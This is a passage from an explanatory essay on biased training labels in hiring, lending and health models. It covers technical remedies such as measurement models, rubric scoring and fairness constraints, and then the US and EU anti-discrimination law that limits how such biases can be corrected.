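Dropping a feature Z can help when, among people who are alike on the other features, Z goes up with the label and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. It can also help when the two relationships have the same sign, if Z is only weakly related to the true outcome. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random error, adding features generally improves the predictions.

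An analyst can calculate the covariance with the label, but usually has to make an assumption about the covariance with the true outcome. The researchers showed that this assumption can determine which model does better, using records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate offending. The model without neighbourhood did better when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, while the model with neighbourhood did better if they offended sufficiently more.

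Their other test used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which does include a measure of illness. Both models predicted cost. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year and selected more Black patients. This evidence is useful to hospitals that have only cost as a label, but a hospital with good data on illness can predict illness directly.

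### Modelling how the record arose

Dropping a feature also discards information that could help correct the record. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) instead recommend a *measurement model*, which treats the true outcome as a hidden quantity. The model describes how the true outcome depends on a person's features and how the record depends on the true outcome.

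Diabetes is a good test because many people who have it don't know they do. An estimated 29% of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Suppose a model trained on diagnoses gives an insured person and an uninsured person the same 10% risk of diabetes. If those percentages apply at every level of risk, the insured person's real risk is 10 ÷ 0.84, or 11.9%, and the uninsured person's is 10 ÷ 0.71, or 14.1%.

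Mikhaeil and colleagues used a more detailed version, in which an uninsured person must be more severely ill to get a diagnosis. They set these severity thresholds using outside research and checked the results against a national survey that measured blood sugar. For both insured and uninsured people, the measurement model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk. Adding insurance status to an ordinary model made it worse, because being uninsured lowers the chance of a diagnosis.

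The researchers also tried the method on simulated arrests. The measurement model predicted offending better than ordinary models did, whether or not those models included neighbourhood, and almost as well as a model trained on offending itself. But the researchers had given it nearly correct values for how neighbourhood relates to offending and how offending relates to arrest. When they supplied a wrong value for the link between neighbourhood and offending, the model's errors again depended on where people lived. Nobody can measure that link well for real crime, so the researchers advise analysts to try a range of values and see how much the predictions change.

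Adriaensen and colleagues do something similar with neural networks. In their lending example, a short program describes the lender's assumed bias against poor neighbourhoods. The network predicts ability to repay, and the program converts this into a prediction of the lender's past decision. Training compares that prediction with the decision on file. If the bias is only in the labels, the lender can remove the program after training and use the network's predictions of ability to repay.

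The developers have to supply the size of the bias, either from knowledge of the lender or from a small sample with both biased and correct labels. If 36% of a group got loans, the lender may have turned away a tenth of the 40% who could repay, or a fifth of the 45% who could repay. Both explanations fit the decisions equally well, so training on those decisions cannot show which is right.

### Scoring applications against a rubric

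These methods need a theory of how the bias arose. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, instead limit the information a model can use to reproduce the bias. They studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then created biased labels by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount, with b between 0 and 2.5.

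Developers usually train models on embeddings of essays and reference letters, which represent the text as numbers. The researchers left out each applicant's stated gender, but the embeddings still revealed it. Given a man and a woman at random, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. To measure bias, they rewrote applications with male or female names, pronouns and similar clues. Their theory predicts this average gap, in points, between the scores of the male and female versions:

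gap = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

The 0.91 is how much the estimated probability that an applicant is male rises when the clues change from female to male. With b at 1, the male version of an application scores about 1.2 points higher than the female version. With b at 2.5, a college that admitted the top 20% of applicants would admit almost no women.

Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a *rubric* of 396 criteria, developed with the admissions staff, on areas such as coursework, work experience and the content of references. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each criterion. The rubric scores could be used to tell a man from a woman only 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on these scores showed almost no gap between male and female versions at any level of added bias. Of all the methods compared, they also admitted the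 most women and the applicants with the highest original scores. They did well on previous grades and scores in the GRE, an admissions test, but were not always best.

A model that used both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased labels better than one that used the rubric alone, but predicted the original scores less well. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe this pattern, and the rubric is a practical way to decide which features to keep.

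The test favoured the rubric, however. The researchers built the rubric around what admissions officers look for and judged it by those officers' scores. If the officers already undervalued some kind of applicant, the experiment would not have revealed it. The added bias also depended only on gender, which the rubric leaves out. In another simulation, the labels were biased towards applicants with degrees in economics, business and engineering, where most students were men. The rubric included those subjects, so the model could learn to favour them too, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew.

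A rubric does not correct biased features either. In the under-recording case, a rubric that included the faulty test score would carry the half-point shortfall into its result.

### Blinding, common cutoffs and less discretion

If the decision rule is at fault, hiding group membership from whoever or whatever applies it can remove the discrimination. This works in the higher-cutoff case, where the college has only a score and a group label. When files contain more information, other facts may reveal the group.

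Isley and colleagues tested blinding by replacing names, pronouns and other clues to gender with neutral wording before converting the text into embeddings. A model could still predict gender correctly 81.3% of the time, so a model trained on biased labels could still give women lower scores. It would nevertheless pass any audit that changed only the removed clues, because blinding would make both versions of the text identical. A college that blinds its files and then audits them by swapping names therefore tests little more than whether the blinding software works.

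They also tried averaging each applicant's predicted score over a male and a female version of the application. This necessarily removes the gap between versions, but it produced classes with fewer women and weaker academic preparation than the rubric did. With no added bias, the embedding model had scored female versions 0.64 points higher. The researchers suggest that gender was a proxy for relevant qualifications that the embeddings did not capture. The officers' own scores showed no significant gender gap after accounting for the rubric criteria, so averaging seems to have removed an advantage that women had earned.

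Blinding can also prevent the correction of biased measurements. A college that cannot see which applicants belong to group B cannot add the half point needed to correct their test scores. In Mikhaeil and colleagues' arrest simulation, removing neighbourhood from the measurement model slightly reduced its accuracy and made its errors depend on neighbourhood. Using group membership to correct measurements raises separate legal questions.

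Applying the same cutoff to everyone corrects a rule that demands more evidence for one group than another, provided someone can enforce the cutoff. In the earlier example of police searches, applying the 20% bar for white pedestrians to everyone would cut the share of Black pedestrians searched from 75% to 50%. But the officers relied partly on behaviour they never wrote down, so a supervisor could not check whether they were applying it. A cutoff on a recorded score is easier to enforce, but it leaves out whatever the officers saw and did not record.

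Limiting decision-makers' discretion leaves them less room to discriminate directly. The larger racial gap that Braun and colleagues found in management jobs is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because they did not vary discretion itself. Discretion can also offset bias in the record, as it did slightly when doctors reviewed the hospital software's recommendations. A hospital that removed the doctors' discretion but kept the label would have lost that correction.

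### Can a constraint on decisions make up for biased labels?

A lender that has only biased labels might train a model to be as accurate as possible on them, subject to a parity criterion. Whether this helps depends on the criterion.

Suppose a lender has 9,000 applicants from group A, of whom 3,600 are qualified, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 400 are qualified. The features perfectly predict who is qualified. The labels are correct for A, but in B they mark 240 of the 400 qualified people as unqualified. The lender doesn't know which labels are wrong, and nothing in the features distinguishes the 240 from the other 160.

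The lender makes 240 errors according to the labels if it accepts the 400 qualified members of B, but only 160 if it rejects them. The most accurate rule according to the labels therefore rejects all of B.

Equal opportunity, checked on the same labels, requires the lender to accept the same share of the people labelled as qualified in each group. Rejecting all of B would then mean rejecting all 3,600 qualified members of A as well. Each step in that direction adds far more recorded errors in A than it saves in B. If s is the share of qualified people whom the lender rejects in both groups, and it accepts nobody unqualified, the number of recorded errors is:

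240 + 3,520s

This is lowest when s is 0, which is the correct rule. The constraint leads the lender to the right decisions without identifying which labels were wrong.

Equalised odds does not, because it also requires equal false positive rates. Measured against the labels, the correct rule has a false positive rate of 29% in B (240 out of 840) and 0 in A. The lender would have to reject qualified people or accept unqualified ones to make the rates match. On these labels, the most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds accepts every qualified person and also 1,543 unqualified members of A, chosen at random.

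| Rule | Errors according to the labels | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept qualified members of A, reject all of B | 160 | 400 |
| Accept every qualified person | 240 | 0 |
| Most accurate rule under equalised odds | 1,783 | 1,543 |
| Reject everyone | 3,760 | 4,000 |

All the labels in group A were correct, but equalised odds harms only the decisions about that group. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct labels, cites experiments in which parity constraints on mislabelled data similarly reduced accuracy for groups whose labels were unaffected.

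### When equal opportunity recovers the right rule

Blum and Stangl prove a general version of this result in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They allow two kinds of bias, both of which affect only group B. Some of its members may be missing from the data, and some of its qualified members may have the wrong label. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The best possible rule accepts the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate in each, at random.
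- Whether a member of B goes missing or gets the wrong label depends only on whether that person is truly qualified, and otherwise on chance.
- The lender has unlimited data, and its rule may treat the groups differently.

Let r be B's share of the population, η the error rate of the best rule and ν the share of B's qualified members with the wrong label. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's qualified and unqualified members who remain in the data. Equal opportunity leads to the best rule if both of these conditions hold:

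(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Rejecting everyone looks more accurate than the best rule if the first condition fails, and accepting everyone does if the second fails. In the example, r is 0.1, η is 0, ν is 0.6 and nobody is missing, so the left-hand sides are 0.88 and 1. Rejecting everyone therefore produces 3,520 extra recorded errors, which is 0.88 times the 4,000 qualified people.

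Equal opportunity leads the lender to the correct rule only if group A is large enough. Suppose the groups swapped sizes, giving B 9,000 members, and the proportion of wrong labels in B stayed the same. The first condition would then give −0.08. Measured against the labels, the correct rule would make 2,160 errors and rejecting everyone would make 1,840, so equal opportunity would lead the lender to reject both groups. The conditions hold for any amount of either bias if B makes up no more than a quarter of the population and η is below a third.

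The lender could also reweight its data. In the example, counting each of B's 160 positive labels 3.5 times would give B the same ratio of positive to negative labels as A. The 160 people would then count as 560, more than the 240 with wrong labels, so accepting qualified members of B would fit the data better than rejecting them.

Reweighting can fail when the two biases occur together. Suppose B has 300 qualified and 900 unqualified members. If 600 of the unqualified are missing from the data and half of the qualified are mislabelled, the data contain 150 positive labels among 600 people. This 25% matches the true share, so reweighting changes nothing. The qualified members of B now have as many negative labels as positive ones, and if slightly more of them were mislabelled, rejecting them all would again look best. Equal opportunity still recovers the right rule here if group A is large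 enough.

Demographic parity works in the label example, although Blum and Stangl regard it as inadequate for both kinds of bias. The correct rule accepts 40% of each group, and wrong labels don't change who is in the data. Demographic parity fails if people are missing from the data. For example, if 200 of B's 400 qualified members were missing, the correct rule would accept 200 of the remaining 800, or 25%, compared with 40% of A.

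In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. They also derive a condition for demographic parity, which reduces to 1 − 2rν > 0 when wrong labels are the only bias and the features reveal qualification. The example meets this reduced condition.

Sharma and Deshpande extend the result for equal opportunity. The constraint can still recover the best rule when that rule is less reliable for some people than for others, as long as its error rate for each person stays below a limit under one half and the groups contain equal shares of qualified people. With arbitrary data, the constraint can recover the decisions of the best rule that declines to judge uncertain cases, if that rule satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it does judge. A lender restricted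 to certain kinds of model can recover the best of them, but only if that model satisfies equal opportunity and would remain the best after small changes to the data. They also show that when bias recurs each time a lender collects new data, the constraint may withstand only a limited number of rounds. They caution that such simple models of bias do not represent the history behind real records.

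Real lenders also have limited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated the case where qualified members of the smaller group are missing from the data. They constrained a model to satisfy equalised odds, which should recover the best rule in this case because the remaining labels are not biased. On average, the constrained model matched the best rule on 84% of new cases when trained on 300 examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. At 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better than the constrained one if no more than a fifth of the smaller group's positive cases were missing. The model had only seven parameters, and a more complex one would probably need more data.

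The constraint did much worse when the groups differed. The best rule in the simulation was wrong 40% of the time. Such a rule accepts 60% of a group's truly qualified members when it accepts half of the group, but 86% of them when it accepts 80% of the group. The best rule therefore violates equal opportunity, and a model that satisfies the constraint cannot match it. With acceptance rates of 50% in the smaller group and 80% in the larger, Akpinar and colleagues found that the constrained model agreed with the best rule on only 42% of cases in the smaller group. Equal shares of qualified people matter less when the features are highly informative. If the features predict qualification perfectly, the correct rule accepts every qualified person in both groups and satisfies equal opportunity whatever the shares.

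### Which fair world could the data have come from?

Choosing a constraint means making an assumption about what unbiased data would look like. In *How to be fair?*, Favier and colleagues examine such assumptions by imagining a fair world and a process that distorts it, then asking which combinations of the two could have produced a given data set.

They consider two fair worlds. In the first, the groups have equal rates of success. In the second, which they call "We're All Equal", people with the same features have the same chance of success whatever their group, but the groups may differ in their features. Friedler and colleagues use that name for an assumption closer to the first world. The distortion can be label bias, which changes some labels, or selection bias, which leaves some people out. In both cases, a person's chance of being affected depends only on their group and true label.

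One of their invented data sets records success by degree and sex:

| Degree | Successful men | Successful women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

If these shares are exact probabilities, label bias in a world with equal success rates could not have produced them. All the men with doctorates succeeded and none with bachelor's degrees did. Random label changes among successful or unsuccessful men would have created exceptions in those rows, so the men's true rate must be 71%. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have a positive label, so label bias can have removed at most a third of women's positive labels. Women's true rate is therefore at most 27% ÷ ⅔, or 41%.

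If men and women with the same degree are equally likely to succeed, label bias fits the data. Women's recorded success rate is exactly two-thirds of men's at every degree level, as it would be if a third of successful women were recorded as unsuccessful. The general test for label bias under this assumption is whether one group's rates are a straight-line function of the other's. Selection bias doesn't fit under the same assumption, because it would make men's odds of success a constant multiple of women's. Men's odds are three times women's at the master's level but infinitely higher at the doctorate level.

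Selection bias in a world with equal overall rates is always possible. Favier and colleagues prove that it can explain any gap whatever, if enough successful or unsuccessful people are missing. Two explanations therefore remain for these data, and they call for different repairs. Suppose the men's data are complete and the only women missing are successful ones. Each successful woman on file then has to stand for 6.75 women to bring the women's rate up to 71%. These are the success rates for women after each repair:

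| | A third of successful women mislabelled | Successful women missing |
|---|---|---|
| Master's | 75% | 87% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 93% |
| All women | 41% | 71% |

If the bias is in the labels, an employer might do reasonably well by leaving sex out of the model. A model based on degree alone would predict success for 70% of people with a master's degree and 90% of those with a doctorate. The true figures are 75% and 100%, so the model underrates everyone a little but treats men and women with the same degree alike. To check whether this remedy is suitable, Favier and colleagues suggest taking a model that uses sex and swapping the sex on each file. The new scores should have a strong linear relation to the old ones.

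### When the assumed bias is the wrong one

Suppose the employer instead trains a model on the data as they are and forces it to predict equal success rates for men and women. If successful women are missing from the data, this overcorrects. Correct predictions average 41% for the 37 women on file and 71% for the 63 men, a gap of 30 points, even though the full population has no gap. To remove the gap on these data, the model would have to overrate women or underrate men.

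Favier and colleagues use this to explain simulations by Wick and colleagues. Models that minimised the gap did well against label bias but overcorrected when the data had selection bias. Selection bias hardly affected a version that measured the gap on a separate sample, which was representative but had no outcome labels. An employer that suspects that people are missing from its data could do the same, since a representative sample is often easier to get without outcome labels than with them.

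In theory, reweighting suits selection bias better than wrong labels, because it restores the weight of people missing from the data. When labels are wrong, it can still produce the right yes/no decisions, as in the lending example, but not the right probabilities. After reweighting, qualified members of B in that example would seem to have a 70% chance of being qualified, when the true figure is 100%. In Favier and colleagues' simulations, however, reweighting did worse than expected against selection bias. They suspected that the type of model was the cause but had no firm explanation.

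A lender can also go wrong by assuming bias where none exists. In the earlier example, 400 members of B have features that suggest they are qualified. If the labels are right after all, only 160 of them are qualified, perhaps because the features that predict repayment well in A predict it poorly in B. The data are the same as before, but rejecting all 400 now causes 160 real errors, while accepting them all, as equal opportunity requires, causes 240. Accepting them therefore causes 80 more errors than rejecting them and leaves 240 people with loans they will struggle to repay.

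Blum and Stangl's theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that the best rule is equally reliable in both groups. The lender cannot confirm that assumption from its own labels, but it could test it by using a more reliable source to check what happened to a random sample of the 400. If nearly all of them were qualified, equal opportunity would be the right repair. If only about 40% were, the lender would need features that predict repayment better in group B.

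## How does anti-discrimination law draw the line?

Anti-discrimination law limits how institutions can use group membership, so a lender that discovers its records underrate one group may not be allowed to correct them in the way that works best. US and European lawyers each distinguish two main kinds of discrimination. These categories overlap with the distinction between a biased record and a discriminatory rule, but don't exactly match it.

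### The tests in American and European law

In American law, *disparate treatment* means intentional discrimination because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, and plaintiffs don't have to prove intent. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 legal actions over algorithms, including both kinds. In one, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, alleged that iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. In another, rental applicants alleged that SafeRent's tenant-screening program had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. Both cases ended in settlements.

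The main federal law on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congress amended it in 1991, and a disparate-impact claim now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
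3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Under the EU's equality directives, *direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Unlike disparate treatment, it doesn't require intent. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule or practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, only specific exceptions.

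Suppose an employer used the test and cutoffs from the three admissions cases, and A and B were racial groups. The law would probably classify the cases like this:

| Case | American employment law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cutoff for B | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Test under-records B | Disparate impact, unless the employer can defend the test | Indirect discrimination, unless the employer can justify the test |
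| Lower mean in B | A disparate impact, but the employer has a strong defence if the test is job-related | A disadvantage for B, but the employer has a strong justification if the test is job-related |

A single cutoff produces a gap whether a group is under-recorded or has a lower mean, so the two cases look alike at the first step. The difference emerges only when the employer has to defend the test.

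"Direct discrimination" is narrower in law than in Friedler and colleagues' sense, which can include a single cutoff applied to everyone. But American disparate treatment also covers an employer who intentionally discriminates by choosing a neutral requirement to keep one group out. A comparison of identical records would miss this because everyone has to meet the same requirement.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

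Disparate-impact law began with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had 95 employees at a power station in Draper, North Carolina, and 14 of them were Black. Before Title VII took effect on 2 July 1965, the company let Black employees work only in the Labor Department. The best-paid jobs there paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments, where all the employees were white.

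In 1955 the company began requiring a high school education for new employees in every department except Labor. When it stopped confining Black employees to Labor in 1965, it required the same education for transfers out of that department. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. That September it began letting existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

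In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The Supreme Court linked such differences to segregated schools, which had long given Black pupils an inferior education.

Thirteen of the Black employees sued. The court of appeals found that the company had no discriminatory purpose and had applied its standards fairly to both races. Checking whether employees with equal records were treated equally would have supported that finding, because a Black employee and a white employee with the same diploma and test scores now qualified for the same jobs. The check would have shown unequal treatment only among longer-serving staff. White employees who had joined the better departments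 before 1955 had never needed a diploma, so the court exempted Black employees who had been in Labor at that time, but not those who joined later.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on the diploma and test requirements. It held that good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and don't measure ability to do the job. The employer had to show that each requirement was related to the job, and Duke Power could not. The company had adopted both without any meaningful study, because managers thought they would improve the workforce in general. White employees without diplomas were still doing their jobs satisfactorily and were promoted at about the same rate as white employees with diplomas.

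A diploma accurately recorded schooling, but it was a poor proxy if the construct is ability to do the job. Suppose ability was unrelated to having a diploma and the census figures applied to Duke Power's applicants. Then 34% of capable white men would have met the requirement, but only 12% of equally capable Black men. Total discrimination would have been 22 percentage points, with no direct discrimination in how the company applied the requirement.

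The Court did not require employers to make up for inferior schooling. It said Title VII does not oblige anyone to hire a person simply because that person has faced discrimination, or to prefer less qualified applicants. If the diploma had been a good guide to job performance, Duke Power could have kept the requirement, even though segregation had helped cause the gap. In Bohren and colleagues' terms, the business-necessity test treats present ability to do the job as the reference qualification.

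The legal test can also miss a biased record. In the under-recording case, the scores rank people correctly within each group, so they would predict job performance well and the employer could probably defend them. Members of B could then win only at the third step, by proposing an equally effective alternative without the half-point penalty.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the *four-fifths rule*. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is substantially lower than another group's if it is less than 80% of that group's rate. In the admissions example, B's rate of 6.7% is 42% of A's 15.9%, so the college fails the rule in all three cases. The rule shows where to investigate, but it can't distinguish a biased test from a higher cutoff or a real difference.

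The result also depends on how selective the institution is. If the college lowered its cutoff from 1 to −1 in the under-recording case, it would admit 84.1% of A and 69.1% of B. The ratio would be 82%, which passes, even though the test would still score every member of B half a point too low.

Chien and colleagues note that the EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and that machine-learning researchers have given it too much weight. They also say the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, but the opinion never mentions it and was issued seven years before the Guidelines.

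### When a correction is itself discrimination

The most exact remedy for under-recording is to add half a point to the score of every member of B. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to adjust employment test scores in this way, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even when the adjustment would give equally able applicants equal chances. Colleges have little more freedom to consider race, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard in 2023.

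Throwing out a test can also be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would have been liable if it had kept the results. An employer that wants to discard results for this reason therefore needs evidence about the exam itself as well as a gap in the results.

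According to Chien and colleagues, some legal scholars regard algorithms that use race to correct a disparity as unlawful disparate treatment, while others would allow them with safeguards. The dispute partly reflects two views of the purpose of anti-discrimination law. On the *anti-classification* view, any different treatment based on a protected characteristic is discriminatory. On the *anti-subordination* view, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that means taking group membership into account.

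A correction that treats everyone alike carries less legal risk. A hospital can predict illness instead of cost without knowing any patient's race, and an employer can replace a faulty test for all applicants. But the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a change made to measure more accurately is easier to defend than the same change made to close a racial gap.

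EU law is somewhat more permissive. Its directives let member states adopt *positive action*, meaning specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic, though EU courts have limited automatic preferences.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Trump administration has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

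On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits have a reason to make decisions by race. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory. It would therefore limit claims in these ways:

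- An employer would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.
- Plaintiffs would need stronger proof that the specific practice caused the gap.
- Plaintiffs would always have to identify an equally effective alternative with less impact, and not only after the employer had justified the practice.

The opinion treats aptitude tests, criminal background checks and high school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related. But Duke Power lost *Griggs* because it could not show that its graduation requirement was related to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, noting that the company introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. However, the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though it accepted that the company had not meant to discriminate.

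According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, a group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed" and said that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination. The opinion is right that a gap alone does not show that an employer did anything wrong, as the lower-mean case illustrates. But if claims were limited to cases of likely intent, they would seldom cover a biased record. An employer can choose a biased proxy because it is cheap or familiar, and the people it harms may be unable to show that anyone intended the harm.

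In June 2026 the EEOC also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). In July the Education Department stopped treating a school policy's unequal effects alone as discrimination, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection procedures be job-related. The EEOC also planned to rescind its own interpretive parts of the Guidelines. In its agenda, it projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

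Two of the EEOC's decisions concern records. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Where arrest records reflect unequal policing, an employer who treats applicants with the same record alike will pass that bias on. In July the EEOC had voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job. The agency considers the data "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws" (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). These counts cannot show where a gap between groups arises, but without them outsiders may not know that the gap exists.

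### What remains in force in the United States

The 1991 amendment to Title VII still sets the three-step test, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law. Withdrawing the EEOC's guidelines does not change the statute, and the EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

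*Mobley v. Workday*, a private suit pending in May 2025, alleges that software for screening job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. Some states and cities have added their own rules. Chien and colleagues list an Illinois law against AI-related discrimination at work and a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. The New York audits compare selection rates between groups, so like the four-fifths rule, they can show a gap but not its source.

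### Do some fairness metrics preserve bias?

The US federal government now interprets anti-discrimination law mainly as a guarantee of equal treatment, or *formal equality*. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU law also aims at *substantive equality*, which means changing the conditions that disadvantage some groups. They think many measures of algorithmic fairness are poorly suited to that aim.

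Their main example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to assign grades when the pandemic prevented exams in 2020. The algorithm adjusted pupils' grades to fit their schools' past results, so strong pupils at schools with weak results got lower grades than they deserved. This disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils. The algorithm used a pupil's school and not their ethnicity, so a claim of ethnic discrimination would normally be for indirect discrimination. After a public outcry, pupils received grades based on their teachers' predictions instead. Wachter and colleagues point out that this corrected the algorithm's mistake but not the unequal schooling behind the schools' past results.

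Wachter and colleagues call a fairness metric *bias preserving* if a model that predicted every recorded label correctly would always satisfy it. Equalised odds is one example. Demographic parity is *bias transforming*, because such a model fails it whenever the rate of positive labels differs between groups. They recommend bias-transforming metrics and argue that a decision-maker who relies on a bias-preserving one may have to justify the resulting gap between groups, because the gap can be initial evidence of indirect discrimination.

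This is persuasive as a legal point, since satisfying equalised odds on biased labels does not justify anything. The classification is less reliable as a guide to remedies. Equal opportunity also counts as bias preserving, yet in the earlier lending example it led the lender to the correct decisions despite wrong labels. Demographic parity removes a gap whatever its cause, and in the preventive treatment example it left more people in the poorer group ill.

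### Bias in training data under the EU AI Act

Discrimination law mostly applies once someone has made a decision or adopted a practice. The EU's AI Act also applies earlier, to the data used to build a system. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring and lending systems, must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

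The Act does not specify how to find such biases, which Ceccon and colleagues regard as a source of legal uncertainty. A provider could include every group in the right numbers and still train a model on labels that underrate one group. Checking labels generally requires evidence from outside the training data, as it did with the hospital software.

Detecting bias also requires knowing which group people belong to. The EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. It also proposed letting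 more developers and users of AI process sensitive data to look for bias.
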